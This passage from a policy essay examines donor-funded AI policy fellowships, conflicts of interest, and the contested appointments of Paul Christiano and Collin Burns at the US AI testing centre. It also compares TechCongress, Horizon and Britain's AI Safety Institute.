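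The most persuasive reply to critics of these fellowships is that, until Congress pays for more staff, an office that turns down a donor-funded engineer will probably get its technical advice from companies, whose interest in the rules is even plainer. House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to figures POGO took from the Brookings Institution. Zwetsloot wanted agencies and Congress to have permanent experts of their own, partly so that company lobbyists would not overpower them, and said he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. Stretton also wanted Congress to pay for more staff.

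### The earlier case of Eric Schmidt

Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. By late 2022 Schmidt had helped pay for dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, including science posts, and reporters had raised many of the same questions about access and divided loyalty. Schmidt is not known for recruiting people who fear extinction, so the complaint does not depend on that belief. The donors' positions differed, though. Schmidt had run a technology company that federal policy could greatly affect, while Moskovitz held a stake in an AI company but his foundation gave mainly to charitable causes. Horizon's fellows also work in Congress, where the rules about a sponsor's interests are stricter on paper.

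### What the controversies changed

Horizon still places fellows in the offices its critics worried about. Its recent notice on Rutgers University's jobs site lists placements in the White House, the Departments of War and Commerce, Senate committees and House members' offices. Open Philanthropy also kept funding RAND after the reports of 2023, giving it $2.5 million in 2024 for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and then another $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

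In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally, but the charity would still gain if Anthropic prospered. The transfer also does not address objections to a foundation's policy aims.

Congress has done less. Stretton had asked the House to copy the Senate's disclosure rule because the House kept no records of its fellows, but the section on fellows in the House's 2022 manual contains no such requirement. When POGO investigated in 2018, people had to visit the Senate's records office in person to find out who paid a Senate fellow, and the House had no disclosure form for its fellows.

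## Appointments contested over the appointee's associations: Paul Christiano and Collin Burns

The people who lead the government's AI testing get much more public attention than fellows who spend a year in a Senate office. In 2024 some staff at the agency responsible reportedly threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's ties to effective altruism, but he got the job. In 2026 Collin Burns lost the directorship after about four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic.

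The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to help carry out the president's executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its scientists and engineers test unreleased models from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, partly to find out whether the models could help someone build chemical or biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*.

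### Christiano and the reported revolt at NIST

Christiano had unusually relevant experience. He has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and ran the team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched the testing project that became METR.

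In a blog post of April 2023, he had also put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He thought it 46% likely that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He warned that such numbers were very imprecise and that his own changed from day to day. He was both concerned about catastrophic risk and an expert in the subject.

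On 7 March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that the Commerce Department had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone. The appointment reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

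VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Readers who doubted the story pointed out that two disgruntled employees would be enough to make it technically true. Others thought it was probably broadly right, since a NIST scientist might well ask a reporter not to say where she worked. The report is decent evidence that some people objected, but poor evidence of a revolt.

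NIST was already under scrutiny over the same network. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties criticised the agency for not announcing a competitive process for research grants connected with the new institute. RAND, which Open Philanthropy funds, was a possible recipient. A scientist who objected to Christiano in March may have been reacting to that dispute as much as to him.

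Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment, telling VentureBeat that the executive order asked the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, among other things, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this. Testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen requires a biologist who can recognise a dangerous answer and someone who can get the model to show everything it can do. Christiano was one of the few people in government who could do the second job, though some readers found Kaushik's claim odd because Christiano is not a chemist or a biologist.

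Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists. NIST was used to carefully measuring things that exist, he said, and testing for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory". He hoped that Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove out NIST's best scientists. But he wrote on X that hiring someone quickly deserved celebration, since the order's deadlines required it.

The scientists' worry is most serious about what the institute chooses to measure, because Christiano's beliefs could have affected its research agenda more easily than its findings. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 22% likely may devote scarce staff to testing for it and leave biased hiring software to others, though the president's order had already made weapons a priority. He may also read an ambiguous result as a warning, but other scientists can repeat the test and check the result.

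Raimondo announced Paul Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety in April 2024. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, focusing on abilities relevant to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. Elizabeth Kelly remained the institute's director, and its technology chief, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST's own staff. Raimondo also named the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich a senior adviser in the same announcement.

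No NIST scientist seems to have resigned publicly over the appointment. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the dispute had not stopped the work Christiano was hired to do. His relations with his colleagues are less clear, because none of them seems to have publicly described working with him.

### Burns's four days

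Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic. He helped write one of the best-known tests of language models' knowledge, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2022 he and his co-authors published a method for finding out what a model internally represents as true, regardless of its answers. Christiano's nonprofit had drawn attention to that problem a year earlier. Few people work on such questions, so two administrations with very different views of AI found candidates in the same small group.

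When the Commerce Department chose Burns in April 2026, Anthropic was in open conflict with the government. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), talks over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI in classified settings had broken down, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The White House had considered an executive order against the company.

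Reports of what happened next differ. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, summarised The Washington Post's account, in which Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* likewise said the administration had pushed him out after four days over his ties to the company.

The conservative news site the Daily Signal gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked Burns, then chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing his paperwork and induction. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

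The accounts disagree about whether Burns had become director. A note at the end of Mitchell's article says the article originally stated that Burns "would leave CAISI", which suggests that he had arrived. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) also said that the centre's director had been hired and then fired within days. The evidence therefore favours the view that he had started, though he could still have been going through induction.

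The accounts are easier to reconcile on the reason for the change. Commerce gave no explanation, and its statement that it changed direction would be true even if it did so because the White House objected. The Post's explanation also fits the timing, since the department replaced a man it had only just chosen. But that explanation rests on people's accounts of a private decision, and nobody in the administration seems to have confirmed it publicly.

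None of these reports says that officials objected to, or asked about, Burns's views on catastrophic risk. The procurement lawyer who thinks extinction is a fantasy would presumably have met the same objection if she had just spent two years in Anthropic's contracts office, while a researcher who feared extinction but had worked only at a university might not have.

Some officials did connect Anthropic's products with the outlook of its staff. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, quoted the Pentagon official Emil Michael, who did not want the defence contractor Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that might have absorbed a policy bias from Anthropic's "culture, their people". Michael was talking about models, in March, and did not mention Burns. But anyone who thinks a company's culture can bias its software will probably also suspect its former researchers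 of bias.

A more careful objection would have been that Burns, a former Anthropic employee, would run the office that tests the company's models while it was fighting the government in court. In June Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, and lifted the order a few weeks later. Mitchell reported that Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That praise would have been much less credible with Burns in charge, though criticism of Anthropic from his office would have been more credible because nobody would have expected it.

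Governments usually deal with this kind of conflict by requiring officials to sell shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. Either step would have been less drastic than removing him, although a testing director who cannot work on Anthropic's models cannot do a large part of the job. Meanwhile, the administration was willing to use Anthropic's work. Mitchell noted a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

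### Chris Fall and the vacant post

Fall looked like a safe choice. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and temporarily led the department's agency for advanced energy research. Earlier he had worked at the Office of Naval Research. A Commerce spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" he would bring. Reports of his appointment mention no tie to an AI company or to effective altruism.

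Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The administration gave no reason. A Commerce official told Curi that the appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The April statement announcing Fall's appointment called him "the next Director" and, as quoted at the time, did not describe the post as temporary. Officials may have omitted that detail in April, or they may have begun calling the appointment temporary only after it ended.

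Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but by 8 November, according to the Associated Press, it had not done so.

The centre lost independence over the same period. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software weaknesses across agencies, and NDTV noted that CAISI was not among the participants.

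Budd addressed his letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier, roughly when Burns left and Fall arrived, to help manage the centre. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story on that report, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An official there attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In the Post's account of Burns's removal, the White House learned of his background only after Commerce had chosen him, which would be an example of such a problem.

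The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

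### Whether a neutral expert was safer

Fall kept the job for about three months and Burns for about four days. Fall's short tenure is very little evidence for or against choosing a neutral expert, because the reason he left is not known. The department may always have meant him to be temporary. If it did not, he may have lost a dispute, disliked the work or received a better offer, and only a lost dispute would show that neutrality had failed to protect him.

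Raman's case is slightly more informative. He has no reported tie to an AI company and was still in charge in November, though he holds the post because he runs the parent agency.

The centre's own record is more useful. It stopped publishing and began answering informally to the White House under directors whose associations nobody had publicly criticised. Having uncontroversial directors therefore did not protect the centre from an administration that wanted closer control of it. It may have prevented something worse, since a White House that distrusted the director might have stopped sending the centre models to test or closed it. But the administration wanted control for reasons that had little to do with who ran the centre, including the growing importance of AI to national security.

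For a foundation placing the lawyer in an agency, this suggests only that she would probably be hired more easily than a former Anthropic researcher and face fewer hostile articles. Once hired, she would be about as exposed as anyone else to a change in policy.

### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

Britain built a similar office partly from the same circles, and it fared better. In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in initial funding. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just urged governments to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI". He had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, so the government had to agree steps with him to manage the conflict of interest. The taskforce, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, put Christiano on its advisory board and worked with the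 testing project he had launched.

Politico reported the same month on links between effective altruism and people and organisations advising the government on AI. Critics complained, much as they did in Washington, that these advisers had shifted ministers' attention towards the risk of extinction and away from harms such as bias and job losses. The advisory board was broader than the complaint implied, as it also included a senior doctor and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

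The criticism does not seem to have weakened the taskforce's successor. In November 2023 the government made the taskforce a permanent AI Safety Institute, which survived the change to a Labour government in 2024. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so critics who had wanted more attention to bias got less. The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

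British politics probably explains much of the difference. Both main parties supported testing advanced models, so a minister who inherited the institute had no reason to treat its founders as the other party's people. The institute also had more money to produce results before anyone reconsidered its future. Comparing two countries cannot separate these explanations, and the British institute has not yet had to work for a government in open conflict with a leading AI company.

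### Why associations decide so early

An official can find out in a few minutes where a candidate has worked, but finding out whether she designs good tests may take a year, because the tests have to be run and other scientists have to look for flaws in them. VentureBeat's report appeared about six weeks before Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, and Burns had no time to produce anything. People who judge a candidate that early have little evidence beyond the candidate's associations.

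The objectors' rank explains the two outcomes at least as well as any difference between the men. In 2024 the reported objections to Christiano came from scientists who could threaten to leave but could not overrule the secretary who wanted him. In 2026, on the Post's account, the objection to Burns came from the White House, which could overrule the department. A candidate with controversial ties can survive objections if the most powerful person involved wants her, but she loses that protection when that person leaves or changes their mind.

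Whether an association helps or hurts a candidate also depends on who is judging it. When the institute signed a research and testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, experience at the company would have been an obvious advantage for a director. Less than two years later, that experience apparently disqualified Burns, who could not have planned for this when he took a research job there.

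Governments could avoid the problem by hiring people with no such ties, but they would have fewer candidates. The companies that build the most advanced models have the most experience testing them, and most of the nonprofits that test from outside grew out of circles worried about catastrophe. There are experts elsewhere, such as Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, who told the Associated Press that testers must examine every step an AI agent takes, since an agent that books the right flight may have made a serious mistake along the way. But Kapoor is well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly, so a government alarmed about catastrophe might object to him. NIST's measurement scientists come closest to neutrality, but they would need time to learn a subject that changes every few months.

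A foundation that recruits twenty people for long careers can reduce this risk by choosing people with different associations, without guessing which ties will become a liability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the next administration will refuse to employ people with a given association. If all twenty recruits share it, the expected loss is six people, but the foundation will lose either none or all of them. If ten have one association and ten have another, and the two chances are independent, the expected loss is still six, but the chance of losing everyone falls to 9%. With four independent groups of five, it falls below 1%.

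This works only if the recruits' associations are really separate. A recruit from Anthropic and another from an Open Philanthropy grantee may look unconnected on a list of fellows, but a hostile reporter would quickly link them. The procurement lawyer, whose career has nothing to do with either organization, would add more protection than a third person from the same circle, even one who was better at testing models.

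## Arrangements that combine the two kinds of recruit

A foundation with twenty places to fill can use different tests for different places. Muehlhauser's argument for a shared outlook applies when the foundation pays someone to work out which AI laws to support, but a fellow in a senator's office works toward goals the senator sets. The foundation could therefore ask applicants for advocacy and strategy research jobs about catastrophic risk, and choose fellows for government without knowing their views on it.

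Muehlhauser's practice came close to this. He found it hard to let people without a longtermist outlook set goals, but said he had made most of his grants to such people. No programme seems to have published a rule of this kind. Separate tests would take little extra work, but people change jobs, and a strategy researcher who moves to a Senate office after two years will still be someone the foundation chose for her beliefs.

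### How TechCongress chooses technologists

TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, comes closest to choosing recruits without regard to their views. It has placed about 140 fellows since 2016. Its founder, Travis Moore, was legislative director for a Democratic congressman when he had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company. He told Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, that this made him "deeply uncomfortable".

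Applicants send two essays, a policy memo and a CV without their name. Moore explained in *Building Representative Government* that the first reviewers cannot see an applicant's name, race, gender, address or political ideology. Each reviewer scores the applications alone, and a senior staff member uses the average scores to pick the top 10% to 20% for interviews. Interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers before discussing them.

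Views on AI risk can still come through, because one of the essays is about motivation, and the twin would probably write about catastrophe in hers. TechCongress also avoids candidates with narrow policy agendas, and Moore told Bordelon that it was a red flag when applicants wanted to work only on AI. The twin could still get in if she would be just as happy to spend her year on another issue, such as broadband.

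The lawyer would have had little chance in TechCongress's early years, when it wanted people with science or engineering backgrounds. According to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, it now also looks for legal and programme experience, and one of its focus areas is how government uses technology. The lawyer would still need to understand technical ideas well enough to explain them to a senator.

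One objection to choosing fellows this way is that they may leave for industry. About a third of TechCongress fellows return to industry, mostly to policy-related jobs, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Horizon reports that a larger share of its alumni stay in policy. But Moore said that two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could, because offices lacked the money to hire more. By late 2025, 35 of more than 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Some fellows therefore leave because there are too few posts, not because they lack commitment. Horizon's fellows can also stay on in agencies and think tanks.

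Moore has given the best argument for considering retention when choosing recruits. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by one of his funders, he estimated that a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year produces three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. Someone who stays four years would then do 40 times as much work as someone who leaves after one. If 30% of a cohort stay four years and the rest leave after one, the average fellow produces 12.7 units. If 45% stay, the average rises to 18.6, so a programme could accept noticeably weaker beginners in exchange for better retention.

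If those figures are right, a foundation should look hard for commitment, even in government posts. But the tripling is Moore's impression, and Lewis found much smaller gains from experience among federal managers. The twin also might not stay in Congress longer than the lawyer.

### Why Ngo put legitimacy and competence first

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a reason to choose government recruits for ability even if a funder is sure the danger is real. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments, and favouring people concerned about AI risk for jobs and grants.

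He argued that outsiders cannot easily check anyone's motives, so they look at who gains power and push back, even against policies with good arguments behind them. He counted conspiratorial news stories and attacks on billionaire philanthropy among the results. He also expected fights over AI to attract people who are extremely good at winning them, which would make seeking power riskier.

Ngo suggested working on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public or designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power over AI. He also suggested giving priority to competence, because more officials will take AI's dangers seriously as those dangers become less speculative, so it matters less whether officials are worried now and more whether they can respond sensibly under stress. By that reasoning, the foundation should send the lawyer to the Senate, because events may persuade her later.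 Ngo did not discuss fellowships. He warned that trying to avoid bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself.

Will Aldred replied that people concerned about AI risk could also get better at winning power struggles. He conceded that this would be uncooperative but thought it worth doing to some degree. But the other side can do the same with more money. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

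Lukas Gloor agreed with much of the argument about competence, but thought that people who dismiss AI risk are somewhat likely to lack important kinds of competence. He said this probably applies much less to policy staff in Washington than to machine learning scientists, who know the technology. Ngo answered that people who take the risk seriously usually lack other kinds of competence. In his experience, skill with abstract ideas tends to come at the expense of skill in complex, fast-moving situations. If Gloor is right, scepticism about AI risk might be some evidence about an engineer's judgement, but very little about the lawyer's.

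A later review of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* on LessWrong argued that Ngo and many readers had underestimated how hard it is to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue. The reviewer thought American elections polarise almost any subject voters care about, so campaigners have to give up some agreement between the parties to gain attention. In September 2026, members of both parties in Congress were alarmed about extinction but the president was not, which doesn't settle whether the reviewer was right. Even if the reviewer was right, a foundation would have reason to send competent people to both parties before their positions harden.

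### When colleagues share a reputation

Ngo wrote that reputational damage accumulates, but gave no figures. An example with invented numbers shows how it could outweigh a recruit's advantages. Suppose a risk-concerned recruit is worth 1 unit more to a programme than a neutral expert, but hiring her adds a 1% chance of a public controversy in which each of her n colleagues loses 5 units. The expected loss is 0.01 × 5 × n, or 0.05n, so the gain exceeds the loss only if she has fewer than 20 colleagues.

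| Colleagues who share her reputation | Gain from choosing her | Expected loss to colleagues | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

In a foundation's first cohort of twenty, each recruit has 19 colleagues, so the twin is barely worth choosing. Once the programme has 100 fellows and alumni, choosing her does far more harm than good. The harm falls on her colleagues, so neither she nor the office that hires her has much reason to consider it.

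Nobody appears to have measured the extra value of a risk-concerned recruit, the added chance of a controversy or the harm it would do to colleagues. The number of colleagues is easier to estimate, but it is still uncertain because reporters decide whom to link together. They might link TechCongress and Horizon fellows, for instance, who toured Capitol Hill together and attended the same launch event in January 2026, according to TechCongress.

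The answer depends heavily on the missing figures. Horizon has kept placing fellows in the offices its critics worried about, so the loss to each colleague may be well below 5. At 0.5, the limit would be 200 colleagues. The critical articles also focused on who paid the fellows, so replacing the twin with the lawyer might not have prevented them. If so, the added chance of a controversy is below 1%, and the limit is even higher.

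The example also assumes that every controversy does further damage. If the first one does most of the harm, a programme that has already had one loses little by hiring more risk-concerned people, while a programme with a clean reputation has the most to lose.

### Mixed cohorts and several donors

A programme can limit these losses by mixing people with different views and associations, which also makes them less likely to share the same errors. TechCongress tries to include a range of ideologies in each cohort and to serve both parties equally. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows with 2026 placements. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine have AI among their subjects, while others work on data privacy, energy or chip exports. Earlier fellows helped write a House report on technology monopolies and organise the Senate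 hearing with OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to TechCongress' *Our Impact*.

TechCongress also spreads its funding. It takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, and no funder provides more than 25% of its budget, according to TechCongress' *About Us*. Its donors include the Knight, Ford and Packard foundations. The Ford Foundation approved $615,000 in 2023, and the Packard Foundation gave $450,000 that year and again in 2026. The programme's funding was different at the start, when LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided some of the first money.

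A 25% limit is expensive for an organisation with one large donor. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of the $30.1 million in grants that Grantable lists for Horizon. To bring that share down to 25%, Horizon would have needed to raise another $17.1 million from other donors or turn down about $5.7 million from Good Ventures. That $5.7 million would pay for about 30 fellows at the $191,000 each that Open Philanthropy set aside for the first cohort.

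TechCongress has also met suspicion, but over its claim to be nonpartisan. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a critical profile, points to Moore's career with Democrats, early support from organisations it calls left-of-center, and the programme's diversity policy. It does not mention fellows' views on AI risk. In Bordelon's 2023 article on industry-funded fellows, TechCongress contrasted its efforts to avoid conflicts of interest with the policies of some other groups.

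The difference probably has more to do with the donors than with the fellows' work. One TechCongress fellow works on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the Washington Examiner scrutinised a Horizon fellow who covered the same subject for the same committee. TechCongress also ran a one-time AI Safety Fellowship in 2024, which offered $190,000 to experienced technologists working in federal agencies and does not seem to have caused a comparable dispute. None of TechCongress's main foundation donors is as well known for a position on AI catastrophe as Open Philanthropy, whose main donor also held a stake in Anthropic. But reporters may simply have looked less closely at TechCongress.

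Having several donors helps less if they all think alike. In mid-2026, employees of the leading AI companies expected to become rich as their firms went public. Many of them care about AI safety and may spend heavily on politics. The policy writer Anton Leicht warned at the time, in *The Flood*, that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington were ready to take the money, and that most of them used similar tactics. He argued that spending that is too narrow and too visible provokes opponents and could make politicians avoid the subject altogether.

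Leicht's example was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the trade, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht worried that a politician who cared about AI safety but disagreed with these groups about other things would learn to keep quiet.

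Leicht admitted that he had liked the draft and accepted that the groups had made a reasonable bet, but he objected that the whole field had made the same one. He wanted donors to build a wider set of organisations before the money arrived. He was writing about lobbying and campaign money, but a fellowship that draws on the same donors could face the same backlash. Twenty fellows placed through four programmes with separate boards would be less exposed than twenty placed through one, though the foundation would pay for four sets of staff.

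### Published terms and recusal

A programme can easily publish how it selects and pays people. TechCongress lists its criteria, which include technical ability, leadership potential and skill at explaining technology, and publishes a copy of its application form. It pays early-career fellows at a rate of $78,000 a year (*The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*) and mid-career fellows $96,750 (*The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*). Horizon also publishes its pay, but its call for the 2027 cohort does not include the written questions.

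Publishing the questions would let critics look for a hidden test of belief, although it would also help applicants rehearse their answers. It would not show how reviewers score those answers, so Horizon could also publish its scoring guide, with examples from past applicants who agree to share them.

Fellows can also disclose their own interests. TechCongress makes each fellow sign a statement that she has no conflict of interest, including from her past and future paid work, her board seats and her partner's finances. But the coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosure alone may backfire.

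Recusal means staying out of a decision in which one has an interest. A fellow could recuse herself by letting other staff handle any bill on which her donor has taken a position. This would answer much of Stretton's objection, but it may leave no one in the office working on the bill who understands it. In 2023 Moore thought Congress needed about 60 technologists on its staff to have one present whenever members discussed policy, and it had just under 30. If the twin withdraws from the testing bill, her senator may have to ask a technology company for help, as Moore did.

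The conflict is sharpest when a donor pays for experts on one subject. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money, and Horizon gave $150,000. Bordelon reported that a former Microsoft executive had proposed the fellowship and helped raise the money, though the association said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. A strict rule would have defeated the purpose of the fellowship by keeping all six off AI bills.

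An office could use a narrower rule, under which the twin might answer the senator's questions and explain how companies test models while another staff member decides which clauses to recommend. The twin would not draft any clause that the donor had publicly backed. The senator would still have the twin's knowledge, but someone else would have to spend time learning the subject, and the twin could still shape the bill by how she explained it.

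TechCongress relies on a different safeguard. It takes no corporate money and holds no policy positions, which it says lets its fellows work on any issue without a conflict. This is convincing about money but less so about policy aims, since large foundations have those too, though no single foundation can end the programme by withdrawing its support.

### Experts on Congress's own payroll

Congress could also hire its own experts, who would not need a donor's funding. The Hewlett Foundation, which funds TechCongress, says the programme will have succeeded when it is no longer necessary. As an example of the harm caused by the lack of such expertise, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2009 law to digitise medical records that did not address how hospitals would transfer them to one another. The omission slowed a scheme on which the government spent $30 billion.

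Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own adviser. Over 23 years the office produced some 750 reports for committees, each approved by a board of about a dozen legislators balanced between the parties. Congress abolished it in the 1990s during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center policy group, estimated that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

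Other proposals from 2026 would build on what exists. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old office. Congress could expand it, pay for more committee staff or create an office that specialises in designing regulations. Hiring Moore's 60 technologists would cost about $11.5 million a year at $191,000 each, the cost of a fellow in Open Philanthropy's first cohort. That is less than reviving the old office would cost.

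Some programmes train existing congressional staff. The *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* at Georgetown's McCourt School accepts aides from both parties who already write or oversee legislation. Companies also teach aides. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies while those companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws.

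With permanent staff there would be no donor, but someone would still have to choose between shared views and expertise. A committee chair who fears an AI catastrophe could hire the twin for that reason, and one who thinks the danger is a fantasy could reject her. Unlike a foundation, though, the chair answers to voters. The old office's balanced board offered some further protection, because a report that merely repeated one party's beliefs would have had trouble getting its approval.

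Congress can also abolish what it creates, as it did in the 1990s. Public money does not guarantee independence either, since the government's AI testing centre stopped publishing its results while still publicly funded. A think tank with outside funding can keep publishing when officials would rather it didn't. Kosar doubted that a new congressional office would attract leading AI experts, because companies pay far more.

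Hiring more congressional staff would cost little compared with federal spending as a whole. Kosar's explanation is that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more.

Donors can help by paying for fellows on a trial basis. In 2020 TechCongress placed fellows to help Congress move its work online during the pandemic. According to TechCongress, the House then created and funded its own digital service. TechCongress hoped its 2024 AI fellowship would likewise persuade agencies to hire their own experts. A foundation that funds fellows this way gives up control over who gets the permanent jobs, and the House might well choose a lawyer over someone who shares the foundation's views on catastrophic risk.
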